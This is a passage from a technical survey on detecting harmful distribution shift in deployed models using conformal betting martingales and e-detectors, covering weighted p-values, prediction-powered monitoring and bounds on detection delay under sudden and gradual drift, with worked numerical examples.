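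average of r_i ≥ average of err_i − (log(1/δ_T) + ψ(λ) × V_t)/(λt).

The r_i can drift in any way, because only their sum matters. In practice, one averages M_t over many values of λ instead of choosing a single value. In the simulation where one class's share rises after every 200 observations, the test based on this bound consistently detected the harmful increase.

However, a running average reacts slowly. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the sets miss 5% of the first 1,000 outcomes and 20% of all later ones. A null hypothesis that limits the miss rate at every step is false from observation 1,001. The running average passes 10% only 500 observations after the change. If raising the alarm with confidence requires an average of 12%, that takes 875 observations. If the operator repairs the model after 400 observations at the higher miss rate, the average peaks at 9.3%. The null hypothesis about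 the average then remains true throughout, although the sets missed twice as often as permitted for those 400 observations.

The limit on the average is the weaker null hypothesis, so an alarm that is valid for it is also valid for the limit at every step, but the reverse is not true.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss given the past is at most α at every step, and their wealth process extends the earlier coverage bet to any loss between 0 and 1. They assume that the true outcome is observed after each prediction, but they don't require observations to be independent. They run one process for each candidate threshold of the prediction sets and discard the thresholds whose wealth reaches 1/δ. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately,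 so it doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold looks best.

An alarm that tests the current risk can still be slow. In the example, a bettor who estimates the miss rate from the whole record also waits about 500 observations to bet, because her estimate stays below 10% until then. Timans and colleagues therefore also use a sliding window of recent observations. With a window of 50, she can start betting within a few dozen observations. The guarantee still holds if the window affects only the size of her bets. If old factors also drop out of her wealth, each new window adds another chance of a false alarm, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. Timans and colleagues caution that windows raise the chance of false alarms.

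Their rule for the bet size is an approximation for general losses,

λ = (m − α)/(v + (m − α)²),

where m and v are the estimated mean and variance of the loss. For coverage errors it is too timid. With m = 0.2 and α = 0.1 it gives 0.59, about half the best value of 1.11, and the delay at δ = 0.05 grows from 67 to about 82 observations. The exact formula is just as simple, so there is no reason to use the approximation here.

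Timans and colleagues ran three experiments with α = δ = 0.1, each repeated 50 times. In the first, they mixed photographs of house numbers into a stream of ordinary photographs, raising their share by five percentage points every 200 steps, and monitored how often an outlier detector was wrong. In the second, they trained a land-use classifier on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 and monitored its prediction sets on images from 2013 to 2017, at 365 steps per year. The miss rate dipped slightly in the second year and then rose sharply. The third used about 12,000 recordings from a naval gas turbine whose compressor slowly wears out.

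In all three, the betting process had the shortest delays of the methods with a false-alarm guarantee. Raising an alarm as soon as a plain running average exceeded the limit gave too many false alarms. This result is weak evidence about the alarm of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from the average.

An operator can make an average more specific by weighting it. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, require that at time t

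Σ a_i × (r_i − τ) ≤ 0, with τ = α + ε,

where the operator fixes each weight a_i, between 0 and 1, before the outcome arrives. If every weight is 1, this limits the running average. If the weight is 1 by day and 0 at night, it limits the daytime average, and the demand forecast from earlier, which misses only by day, violates it. Li and Zhu note that such a constraint is still weaker than coverage at every step.

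They use the constraints to look for the forecasting method with the narrowest intervals among those whose coverage is good enough. They reject a method once the lower bound on its weighted average exceeds τ, and certify it only when the upper bound is below τ. If τ lies between the bounds, the method remains undecided. They simulated six methods at a nominal coverage of 95%, with 3,000 observations and 1,000 repetitions. In the simulation without drift, the margin on either side of the estimate averaged 3.6 percentage points after 750 observations and 1.9 after 2,250, which is wide for a miss rate of 5%.

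One of the six methods had a miss rate of exactly 5%, equal to the limit τ, and was certified in only 0.1% of runs. More data would not have helped much. For any fixed time t, the probability of certification by time t is a continuous function of the miss rate, so if it is at most δ for every miss rate above τ, it is also at most δ at τ itself, however large t is. Conformal prediction aims for a miss rate of almost exactly α, so an operator who wants a certificate of good coverage, and not just the absence of an alarm, has to set the limit somewhat above α. The number of observations needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the miss rate and the limit.

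### Reweighting to absorb covariate shift

A tolerance treats every cause of lost coverage alike. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead allows any change in the inputs that reweighting can correct. Its example is a model that predicts the risk of sepsis from a patient's age. An influx of young adults, whom the training data represent well, should not set off an alarm, but an influx of patients older than any in the training data should, as should a new microbe especially dangerous to children.

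Let w(x) be the density of input x after the shift divided by its density before. The null hypothesis has two parts: the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, and the inputs have changed exactly as w describes. Each calibration observation gets a weight proportional to w at its input, as does the new observation, and the weights add up to 1. The weighted conformal p-value is

p = (total weight of scores above the new score) + U × (total weight of scores equal to it),

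where U is a uniform random number and the new score counts as equal to itself. With equal weights this is the ordinary conformal p-value. The bettor then bets on the weighted p-values as before, which gives a weighted conformal test martingale.

In the earlier population, the sets miss 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, and the share of hard cases rises from 20% to 50%. Easy cases therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hard ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Of 1,000 calibration scores, about 40 easy and 60 hard ones lie above the threshold q. They make up 10% of the total without weights and (40 × 0.625 + 60 × 2.5)/1,000 = 17.5% with them, which equals the share of new scores above q. The weighted p-values are therefore uniform again, and the bettor cannot expect to profit.

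An operator who relies on this martingale has to use the same weights for the prediction sets. If the sets keep their old threshold, they cover only 82.5% of outcomes after the shift, and the weighted martingale raises no alarm because its weights correct for the shift.

Prinster and colleagues estimate w by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two samples are equally large, the classifier's odds that an input is new estimate w. The main martingale switches from equal to estimated weights when the wealth of a second conformal test martingale passes a set level. This second martingale uses only the inputs and scores each by its distance to its nearest neighbour.

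The pair of martingales also helps to find the cause of an alarm. If only the main martingale raises one, Prinster and colleagues diagnose concept shift. This diagnosis depends on the input martingale having enough power to detect a change in the inputs. If both martingales raise an alarm, the diagnosis is a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting. This is less reliable, because a mild covariate shift that coincides with a concept shift will also set off both.

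### How far the guarantee for weighted p-values extends

The weighted p-values are independent and uniform under the null hypothesis only if a further condition holds, which Prinster and colleagues call bag sufficiency. This condition requires that, given the unordered collection of past observations, the next observation does not depend on their order. Prinster and colleagues omitted it from the first four versions of the paper and added it after a review of the proofs with the AI model Claude Opus 5 showed that it was missing.

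Their counterexample has three observations. The first two are fair coin tosses, coded 0 and 1. The third is 1 if the tosses came out 0, 1; 0 if they came out 1, 0; and another fair toss if they matched. Each p-value is uniform, but when the second p-value is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12, and a bettor who knows this can expect a profit of 8.3% from a bet on the third. Under the covariate-shift null hypothesis, the observations are independent, so the condition holds.

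Another gap remains because, after adaptation begins, the software compares every new score with the same fixed calibration sample, which makes the p-values dependent in the way described in the last section. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies directly only to the first p-value after adaptation. To extend it, they either draw a new calibration sample for every observation or assume that the sample matches the true score distribution exactly. The error from ignoring the dependence is probably small with a large sample and a short monitoring period, but weighting increases it by reducing the effective sample size. In the example with easy and hard cases, 1,000 weighted calibration scores are equivalent to about 640 unweighted ones.

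Badly estimated weights can cause false alarms or hide real changes. If the classifier finds no difference between old and new inputs, the weights stay equal. In the example, 17.5% of the p-values then fall below 0.1, and the bettor gains wealth from a shift that the null hypothesis was meant to allow. If the classifier overestimates the shift and puts the share of hard cases at 80%, the weighted calibration sample has 25% of its weight above q. If a concept shift then raises the miss rate on hard cases from 30% to 45%, and their true share is 50%, 25% of new scores also exceed q, so a bettor who watches only that threshold detects no change.

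Prinster and colleagues demonstrated the first problem on artificial data in which no straight line separates the old inputs from the new ones. Logistic regression could not estimate the weights, so coverage rose well above its target and the martingale raised an alarm. When a small neural network estimated the weights instead, coverage stayed on target and the martingale raised no unnecessary alarm. An alarm therefore means that either the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or the weights are wrong. Even a good estimator has little data right after a shift, so the martingale's wealth can rise for a while and then level off.

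Inputs far outside the calibration data are harder still. The new observation then carries nearly all the weight, so its p-value is close to the random number U, and the prediction set includes every possible outcome, which guarantees coverage but makes the set useless. Prinster and colleagues replace U with 0 in such cases, which makes the p-value small and moves wealth towards the alarm threshold. This is sensible in practice, but it makes p-values smaller than uniform even under the null hypothesis, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

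### What the WATCH experiments found

The first experiment used survey data on medical spending, with a target coverage of 90% and a covariate shift after the first 500 of 3,000 test observations. The average coverage of ordinary conformal sets over 200 runs rose after the shift, yet the unweighted martingale raised an alarm. The weighted martingale did not, and its prediction sets became narrower while keeping their coverage.

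In a second experiment, Prinster and colleagues brightened photographs. With the mildest brightening and more than half the images untouched, only the unweighted martingale raised an alarm. With stronger brightening and 40% untouched, the weighted martingale's wealth grew but stayed below the alarm threshold. It crossed the threshold at the strongest setting, with 30% untouched. These results are averages over only five runs.

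They also measured detection delay after harmful concept shifts, and compared the martingales with the alarm of Podkopaev and Ramdas at zero tolerance. The table shows the average delay in observations, and all results use weighted prediction sets. The detectors in the first two columns have a false-alarm probability of 1%, and those in the last two have an average run length of 20,000.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Test on coverage errors | Weighted Shiryaev–Roberts | Change detector on coverage errors |
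|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

In the first comparison, the martingale is three to five times as fast, partly because it uses the size of every score, while the other test uses only coverage errors and must allow for uncertainty about the source risk. The martingale's null hypothesis is also narrower, so some of its speed may come from reacting to changes the other test ignores.

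With an average run length of 20,000, the gap nearly disappears. Prinster and colleagues describe their method as significantly faster here too, but on the bike data the two are tied. Their method has a clearer advantage in computing time. The change detector starts a new test at every observation and keeps them all running, so it took 82 seconds per run on the medical data, compared with 0.7 seconds for the weighted Shiryaev–Roberts rule. Weighting hardly slows detection, since the unweighted martingale's delays were within three or four observations of the weighted one's on all three datasets.

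### When outcomes arrive late or not at all

All these alarms need the true outcome of each prediction. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed theirs to work with outcomes that arrive late or in batches. If every outcome arrives 50 predictions late, the alarm comes about 50 predictions later, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

When labels arrive late, false alarms can occur if the delay depends on the outcome. Suppose a model predicts the length of hospital stays, and its intervals miss 20% of stays under a week and 5% of longer ones. If a third of stays are short, the overall miss rate is the promised 10%. But in the first week, only short stays have ended, so an operator who processes outcomes as they arrive sees a miss rate of 20% and may raise a false alarm. Processing outcomes in the order of the predictions avoids this, but requires waiting for the longest stays to end.

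If outcomes are expensive, the operator can obtain them for a random sample of predictions. The coverage bet stays valid but takes longer to detect drift. Detecting a doubled miss rate takes 67 labeled observations, so with one label for every 20 predictions, it takes about 1,340 predictions.

Without outcomes, no method can detect every loss of coverage. Suppose a new treatment shortens every hospital stay by two days, while the patients admitted are the same as before. The inputs have the same distribution, and so does everything computed from them, including the predictions, the prediction sets and any estimate of the model's error. An alarm that uses only these quantities therefore goes off with the same probability as if nothing had changed, which is at most δ, even if coverage falls to zero.

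Label-free monitors therefore have to assume something about how inputs and outcomes are related. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that class frequencies may change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so a change in the frequencies shows up in the inputs. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) makes the general point that, with such assumptions, operators can detect more than covariate shift even without labels.

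In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt the alarm of Podkopaev and Ramdas by replacing the true errors with estimates from a second model. They also calibrate the alarm's threshold because these estimates are imperfect. They report good detection and false-alarm control on real datasets with covariate shift, label shift and changes over time.

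The second model has to remain informative after the shift. In the population of easy and hard cases, it would learn miss rates of 5% and 30%, respectively. If the share of hard cases rises from 20% to 50%, its average estimate correctly rises from 10% to 17.5%. If instead the share stays at 20% and the miss rate on hard cases doubles to 60%, the true overall miss rate rises to 16%, but the estimate stays at 10%.

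### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A small number of true outcomes can correct the estimates of a second model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, assume that each round of monitoring brings some labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. A second model, which could be a large language model or the deployed model itself, supplies synthetic labels for all of them. The estimated risk for the round is

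η × (average synthetic loss, unlabelled cases) + (average true loss, labelled cases) − η × (average synthetic loss, labelled cases),

where η ≥ 0 sets how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels. Suppose η = 1 and the synthetic labels put the miss rate at 14% among 1,000 unlabelled cases. Among 20 labelled cases, the true miss rate is 20% and the synthetic one is 15%. The estimate is 14% + 20% − 15% = 19%.

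If labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, the two synthetic terms cancel on average, and the estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is. Zhang and colleagues feed these estimates into the procedure of Podkopaev and Ramdas, keeping its null hypothesis about the running risk, its empirical-Bernstein bound and its limit of δ_S + δ_T on the false-alarm probability. The operator may adjust η each round, using only earlier data.

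The precision of the estimate depends on the quality of the second model. Suppose a round has 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, and both true and synthetic errors occur at a rate of 20%. If their correlation is 0.8, the estimate with η = 1 is as precise as one from 48 labelled cases alone. If it is 0.3, the estimate is only as precise as one from 14 labelled cases, so the operator would do better to ignore the synthetic labels by setting η to 0. Zhang and colleagues report faster and more accurate detection than with fully supervised or label-free methods in image classification, in monitoring a language model with another as judge, and in a telecommunications task.

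Their guarantee, which they call assumption-free, holds for any second model and any pattern of drift, but it requires independent data, at least one true label in every round, and labelled cases that are representative of that round. The last requirement is easy to violate. If a hospital confirms diagnoses only for patients who seem seriously ill, the labelled cases differ from the rest, the synthetic terms no longer cancel, and the guarantee fails. To avoid this, the operator has to choose at random which cases to label.

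## Theory of detection delay under sudden and gradual drift

Most delays in the earlier sections are calculated for a bettor who starts at the moment of the change with wealth 1. In practice the alarm has usually been running for a long time by then, and its wealth has been shrinking. For years there was little theory about how much this lengthens the delay. In 2024 Vovk and colleagues wrote that they had studied the efficiency of the conformal CUSUM rule theoretically only "in a very basic way", and they asked for stronger results. Several papers from 2026 prove upper and lower bounds, which show that the delay must grow with the logarithm of T, the number of observations before the change, but need not grow faster.

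### The cost of betting before the change

Suppose coverage falls from 90% to 80% after T = 4,000 observations, the alarm threshold is 20 (δ = 0.05), and the bettor bets on a miss rate of 20% from the start. A miss doubles her wealth and a hit multiplies it by 0.889. Before the change, when the sets miss 10% of outcomes, her log wealth changes by an average of 0.1 × log 2 + 0.9 × log 0.889 = −0.0367 per observation, so it falls by about 147 over 4,000 observations. After the change, it rises by an average of 0.0444 per observation. She therefore needs about (147 + 3.0)/0.0444 ≈ 3,400 observations to reach the threshold, compared with about 67 if she had known T and waited until then to start betting. Each observation before the change adds about 0.83 observations to the delay.

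The gambler's bets are fair before the change, so her expected wealth stays at 1 until then. But that average depends on rare lucky runs, and her wealth typically shrinks.

A smaller bet loses less before the change. If she bets on a miss rate of 11.2%, her log wealth falls by only 3.0 before the change, and she needs about 500 observations after it to raise an alarm. But a smaller bet detects early changes more slowly. With T = 0, she needs about 250 observations instead of 67. The best bet size therefore depends on T, which she doesn't know.

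In the band method for fixed calibration samples, a smaller bet does not help even that much, because the fee is proportional to the bet. Liu and colleagues prove that with a constant bet the expected delay is at least

(1 − δ) × T × (loss per unit bet before the change)/(gain per unit bet after it),

and the size of the bet cancels out of the ratio. In the earlier example with 1,000 calibration scores and forecast errors whose spread rises by 28%, the loss is about 0.043 and the gain 0.036. The bettor therefore needs at least one observation after the change for every observation before it.

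This bound does not cover a bettor who changes her bets as she learns. If she estimates the miss rate from the whole record and bets only when the estimate is above 10%, she loses little before the change. Afterwards, however, the 4,000 old observations keep her estimate low, and it reaches only 11.1% after 500 new ones. By my rough arithmetic, she needs about 700 new observations to detect the change, and the delay grows roughly with the square root of T.

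### A new bettor at every step

An alarm can avoid most of this loss by starting a new bettor at every time step. Bettor s begins with an amount w_s, keeps it in cash until observation s arrives, and then bets as if the change had just happened. Let W_{s,t} be the product of her betting factors from observation s to observation t. The alarm statistic is the total wealth of everyone who has started,

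S_t = w_1 × W_{1,t} + w_2 × W_{2,t} + … + w_t × W_{t,t}.

The bettor who starts at T + 1 loses nothing before the change. If all bettors use the same bet, the operator doesn't have to track them separately, because S_t equals the latest factor times (S_{t−1} + w_t).

The weights w_s determine which false-alarm guarantee holds. If they sum to at most 1, an alarm at S_t ≥ 1/δ has a false-alarm probability of at most δ. The proof adds to S_t the cash of all bettors who have not started yet. This total starts at no more than 1 and is never negative. When nothing has changed, every bettor either holds cash or plays a game that is fair or worse, so the expected total never rises. By Ville's inequality, the total reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The same bound holds for S_t because it never exceeds the total.

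Now give every bettor one full unit, which makes S_t an e-detector. The money still waiting is infinite, so this proof fails, but the first section's argument about the number of entrants still works. Let τ be any stopping time with a finite mean. Whether bettor s gets to start before the alarm depends only on the first s − 1 observations, and if she does start, her expected wealth at τ is at most 1. Adding up over all bettors gives

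E[S_τ] ≤ P(τ ≥ 1) + P(τ ≥ 2) + … = E[τ].

Shin and colleagues define e-detectors by this inequality. If τ is the first time that S_t reaches γ, the inequality implies that the average run length is at least γ. This bound holds trivially if τ has an infinite mean. Applying the same inequality to the earlier of τ and m gives γ × P(τ ≤ m) ≤ m, which proves the limit on early false alarms stated above.

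Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show in a single theorem that, for any fixed weights and any threshold b, the false-alarm probability is at most the sum of the weights divided by b, and the average run length is at least b divided by the largest weight.

### Choosing the weights

The bettor who starts right after the change has to make up for her small starting amount, which costs log(1/w_{T+1}) in log wealth. The weights should therefore shrink as slowly as possible while still adding up to 1. Halving the weight at every step would cost 0.69 per observation before the change, far more than the 0.037 that the constant bet loses. Weights proportional to 1/s would cost only log T, but their sum is infinite. Liu and colleagues use weights that shrink only slightly faster:

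w_s = log 2 × (1/log(s + 1) − 1/log(s + 2)).

The sum telescopes to log 2/log 2 = 1. The penalty is about log T + 2 log log T.

In the example, w_4001 is about 2.5 millionths. The bettor who starts there has to multiply her money by about 8 million to bring the total to 20. This requires a log wealth of 15.9, which takes about 360 observations to reach. The table compares this with the constant bet for other values of T. All figures assume that the bettors bet on the correct new miss rate of 20%.

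| Observations before the change | One bettor from the start | A new bettor at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 90 |
| 100 | 150 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 890 | 320 |
| 4,000 | 3,400 | 360 |
| 100,000 | 83,000 | 450 |

Restarting adds little delay even when the change comes early. The first bettor receives 37% of the money, so log wealth is never more than 1.0 below that of the constant bet, a gap that takes about 22 observations to make up.

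If the bettors must also learn the new miss rate, the delay grows by about 70 observations, according to the earlier estimate, for a total of 430. An operator who knows that monitoring will end after 10,000 observations can use equal weights of 1/10,000, which shorten the delay for a known miss rate to about 275.

With unit weights, restarting adds no delay. For γ = 10,000, the delay is about log(10,000)/0.0444 ≈ 210 observations for any T. The drawback is that false alarms will occur. Shin and colleagues noted in 2023 that weights summing to at most 1 give the stricter guarantee, but that the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the change time, so the worst-case delay is unbounded.

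### A market with three assets

Liu and colleagues apply restarts to the band method. The method's penalty of |λ_t| × c has a kink at λ_t = 0, which causes problems for standard rules that learn the bet. Besides using a cut-off for small bets, Shaer and colleagues therefore needed to smooth the kink, limit the size of the bets and, in some experiments, add a warm-up period without bets. Each of these choices has a setting whose good values depend on how long the quiet period lasts.

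Liu and colleagues remove the kink by treating each bet as an investment in three assets. With u_t the share of calibration scores that are at most the new score, the assets multiply the money in them by

- 1 for cash,
- 1 + κ(u_t − 0.5 − c) for the "up" asset, and
- 1 + κ(0.5 − u_t − c) for the "down" asset.

A bet of λ_t = 0.5 puts half the money in the up asset and leaves half in cash. With n = 1,000, ρ = 0.05 and u_t = 0.9, the up asset multiplies its half by 1.66, so the whole portfolio grows by a factor of 1.33, as in the earlier table of fees. The portfolio's return is linear in the three shares, so methods from portfolio theory apply.

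An investor who holds both risky assets pays the fee on each, even though her bets partly cancel. With 30% in the up asset and 10% in the down asset, she makes a net bet of 0.2 but pays the fee on 0.4. Liu and colleagues therefore use the market only to choose the net bet. They run the alarm on the original wealth process, where the fee applies only to the net bet, so its wealth never falls below the portfolio's.

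Liu and colleagues choose the shares with the universal portfolio, which Thomas Cover introduced in 1991. It spreads the money over all constant portfolios, which keep fixed shares in the three assets. After m observations, on any data, it holds at least 1/(2m + 1) of what the best constant portfolio would hold. Liu and colleagues start a new universal portfolio at every step, with the weights above. The only settings left are δ and ρ.

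Their delay bound depends on the signal strength Δ, the distance of the average u_t from 0.5 after the change, minus c. If Δ is positive for the given calibration sample, the expected delay is at most

(20/Δ²) × (log(1/δ) + log(T + 3) + 2 log log(T + 3)) + (40/Δ²) × log(40/Δ²) + 192/Δ².

The first part contains the alarm threshold and the penalty for not knowing T. The rest is a statistical penalty that doesn't depend on T.

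The formula is useful for showing how the delay grows, but not for predicting its length. For normal scores that shift by one standard deviation, with n = 1,000, ρ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and T = 4,000, it gives a delay of about 16,000 observations, whereas the median delay in simulations was 54.

Computation also limits the method. A direct implementation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations. Liu and colleagues found a faster exact algorithm that processes 12,000 observations in 43 seconds instead of 242, but it needs nearly 8 gigabytes of memory.

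### Why the delay must grow with T

No alarm with a bounded false-alarm probability can avoid a logarithmic term in its detection delay, even when both distributions are known. To illustrate the argument of Liu and colleagues, suppose an alarm with δ = 0.05 could detect the doubled miss rate within 110 observations with probability 90%, for every T between 4,000 and 8,000.

1. Cut the first 4,000 observations of this range into 36 separate windows of 110. When nothing has changed, the chances that the alarm goes off in each window add up to at most 0.05, so in some window the chance is at most 0.05/36 ≈ 0.0014.
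2. Now let the change happen at the start of that window. The alarm must then go off inside it with probability at least 0.9.
3. Only the 110 observations in the window distinguish the two situations, and each contributes a divergence of 0.0444, or 4.9 in total.
4. Raising the probability of an event from p to q requires a total divergence of at least q × log(1/p) − log 2, whatever the event. Here that is 0.9 × log(720) − 0.69 ≈ 5.2, more than the 4.9 available.

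So no such alarm exists. When the change comes later, there are more windows, so the smallest chance of a false alarm in any one window is lower and the required delay grows with log T. This argument does not apply to an alarm that controls only the average run length, because its chances of a false alarm do not have to add up to a small number.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a sharper version. An alarm with a bounded false-alarm probability needs at least about (log T)/D observations to detect late changes reliably, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. For the doubled miss rate and T = 4,000, this bound is about 190 observations, while the restarted bettors need 360. The threshold of 20 accounts for 67 of the extra observations, and the additional 2 log log T in the weights accounts for roughly 100. Both terms become negligible relative to log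 T as T grows, but they matter in practice.

### Late changes and conformal p-values

A bettor who uses conformal p-values with a growing reference sample also loses wealth before the change, and afterwards the signal fades as new scores join the sample. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which scores are uniform between 0 and 1 before the change and have a density proportional to e^u afterwards. The bettor uses this density as her betting function. Before the change, she loses 0.041 in log wealth per observation on average. Each p-value can add at most 0.459, so if the change comes after T observations, recovering the average loss takes at least 0.09T more, even if every p-value adds the maximum.

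The true delay in this example is probably much longer. The average gain in log wealth starts at 0.041 per observation and shrinks to zero by the time the sample holds about as many new scores as old ones. By then log wealth has recovered less than 40% of its earlier loss, and it starts to fall again. If T is large, the alarm would most likely never go off.

Dividing the money between several bets does not solve the problem, and the CUSUM rule does not always solve it either. In another of their examples, half the money is bet on a density proportional to e^u and half on one proportional to e^(−u/2). Both bets lose before the change, but the first loses four times as fast, so by the time of the change nearly all the remaining wealth is in the second. The first bet is the right one after the change, but CUSUM resets only the total wealth, not its division between the bets, and the first needs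 about 0.43 × T observations to overtake the second.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas place the change at T = √γ and conclude that the delay of conformal CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts can be of order √γ, even though a delay of order log γ is possible. The square root comes from this choice of T, because the delay they prove is proportional to T. For γ = 10,000, the change comes after 100 observations and the delay is only about 43. If the change came after 4,000 observations, the delay would be about 1,700.

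A second example supports the same conclusion but is less informative, because the bettor makes a linear bet and the change leaves the average p-value at 0.5. She therefore could not profit from the change under any restarting rule.

These examples show how a single bet or a fixed mixture can fail. They do not cover strategies that keep moving capital between accounts, such as the Simple Jumper. CUSUM with one well-chosen bet has no division of capital to reset, so it already behaves like a newly started test.

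### Learned scores

The remedy of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas is to restart the whole mixture at every step, including its division among bets. They also let the alarm learn which ranks have become more common:

1. Divide the stream into short blocks of a length fixed in advance.
2. At the end of each block, make a histogram of its p-values.
3. During the next block, reorder the possible ranks so that those in the tallest bins of the histogram count as the highest.
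4. Bet that high ranks will be common, using a fixed list of increasing betting functions.

After a change of any shape, the reordered p-values tend to be large, so increasing functions are enough. Because the reordering depends only on earlier p-values, the reordered p-values remain independent and uniform when the data are exchangeable. Learning from the raw observations instead would break this guarantee.

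If D is positive and finite and the initial score loses no information, the delay is at most about (log T)/D with weights that sum to 1, and about (log γ)/D with unit weights. Both upper bounds match the lower bounds to first order, including the constant. Among alarms that control the average run length, the lower bound applies to those that also keep the chance of a false alarm within m observations below m/γ.

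These results are asymptotic, and the published settings are far from the limit. At T = 4,000 a block contains three observations. The number of bins is the eighth root of the logarithm of the time, rounded down to a power of two, so the histogram has a single bin until about 10¹¹¹ observations have arrived. With one bin there is nothing to reorder, so in a stream of any realistic length the alarm uses the original ranks and responds only when p-values become larger. The list of betting functions can also delay detection. The 50th function starts with a share of 2⁻⁵⁰, and at a growth rate of 0.0444 it needs about 780 observations to make up for that.

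Longer blocks, more bins and a shorter list all preserve the false-alarm guarantee, but the proof of the optimal delay does not cover them. The simulations by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use fixed scores and a few fixed bets, so they are evidence for restarting but not for learned scores.

### How much history the alarm needs

The results for conformal p-values assume that T grows. If T stays fixed while data keep arriving, the stream differs only in its first T observations from one that followed the new distribution from the start. An alarm that is valid for every distribution must treat a stream that always followed the new distribution as unchanged, so it goes off on that stream with probability at most δ. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use this to prove that for any fixed T some changes are nearly undetectable. If the new distribution draws from the old one with probability 1 − ε, replacing the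 first T observations with draws from the new distribution changes the probability of an alarm by at most Tε. The alarm therefore goes off on the changed stream with probability at most δ + Tε, however long it runs.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, note that the expected delay is infinite when the false-alarm probability is bounded by δ. A stream that follows the new distribution from the start has no change, so with probability at least 1 − δ the alarm never sounds on it. If the old and new distributions can produce the same values, the alarm also has a positive probability of never sounding when the first T observations come from the old distribution and the rest from the new. The theorems for this setting therefore state that the delay is short with high probability, and they let T grow so that this probability can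 approach 1. When the average run length is instead kept to at least γ, T must be much larger than log γ, to provide enough history, and much smaller than γ, so that a false alarm is unlikely to come first.

Alarms with an outside baseline, such as a known α or a separate calibration sample, don't need this history, so the bound of Liu and colleagues holds even for T = 0.

Saha and Ramdas also construct an alarm for coverage errors, or any loss between 0 and 1, that knows neither the old nor the new miss rate. For every candidate rate θ, it runs restarted bettors against the hypothesis that the rate has always been θ. The alarm statistic is the lowest of all these totals, so every candidate must become implausible. In the example, the 4,000 old observations refute rates near 20%, and the new observations refute rates near 10%. With weights that sum to at most 1, the delay is about

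(log(1/δ) + log(1/w_{T+1}))/D,

the same as for restarted bettors who know that the old rate was 10%. To first order, then, an operator with a long record pays nothing for an unknown baseline. This makes the alarm attractive when the calibration sample may have been an unlucky one.

### Gradual drift

When coverage declines slowly, each observation at first provides almost no evidence of the change. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends the classical theory to this case. It defines g(m) as the sum of the divergences of the first m post-change observations from the old distribution. After a sudden change, each observation adds the same divergence D, so g(m) = m × D. In both cases, the delay is approximately the m at which g(m) reaches the logarithm of the threshold. The theorems assume independent data and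 a known old distribution, and they control the average run length, but the same calculation gives an approximation for a bettor with a bounded false-alarm probability.

Let the miss rate rise by s per observation, so that it is α + sm at the m-th observation of the drift. Suppose the bettor knows when the drift starts and how fast it is, and always backs the current rate. For small changes the divergence between miss rates α + x and α is about x²/(2α(1 − α)). Adding this up with x = sm gives

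g(m) ≈ s²m³/(6α(1 − α)).

Setting g(m) equal to log(1/δ) and solving for m gives a delay of about

(6α(1 − α) × log(1/δ)/s²)^(1/3).

If coverage falls from 90% to 80% over 1,000 observations, s is 0.0001 and the delay is about 550 observations, or about 565 with exact divergences. The table compares different drift speeds. Extra misses are misses before the alarm in excess of the promised 10%.

| Coverage falls ten points | Delay | Miss rate at the alarm | Extra misses |
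|---|---|---|---|
| at once | 67 | 20% | 7 |
| over 1,000 observations | 550 | 15.5% | 15 |
| over 10,000 observations | 2,500 | 12.5% | 32 |

A drift that is ten times slower takes almost five times as long to detect, but coverage has fallen less by then, so the number of extra misses only doubles.

A bettor who doesn't know when the drift starts needs much longer to detect it. With the restart weights and T = 4,000, the required log wealth rises from 3.0 to 15.9, and the alarm comes after about 1,000 observations, just as the drift is ending. Knowing the shape of the drift matters less than knowing when it starts. Restarted bettors who all bet on a constant miss rate of 20% need about 1,090 observations, because those who start halfway through the drift avoid its unprofitable first half.

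Most theorems on distribution-free alarms, including the delay bounds of Liu and colleagues, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, and Saha and Ramdas, assume a single sudden change from one fixed distribution to another. Liu and colleagues name gradual and recurring changes as a gap in their theory, although their alarm also detected gradual drift in simulations. Their guarantee that restarted portfolios nearly match the best constant bet from any starting time still applies to such changes, because it holds for every sequence of data. The false-alarm guarantees don't depend on the form of the drift, since they concern only data without a change.

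Evidence can also fade, for example when the data slowly return to their old distribution. Liang and colleagues show that their theory still holds if the divergence shrinks more slowly than 1/m, but fails if it shrinks like 1/m, because the total evidence then grows only with log m. If the reference sample keeps growing, the evidence from a sudden change fades even faster, because the contrast between new scores and the sample shrinks like T/(T + m) and the divergence shrinks roughly like the square of that. The total evidence therefore stays finite.

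A growing sample can absorb a slow drift in the same way. During a long, steady drift, new observations differ from the growing sample by about half as much as they would from a fixed one, so each observation provides about a quarter as much evidence. Once the drift levels off, this difference gradually disappears.

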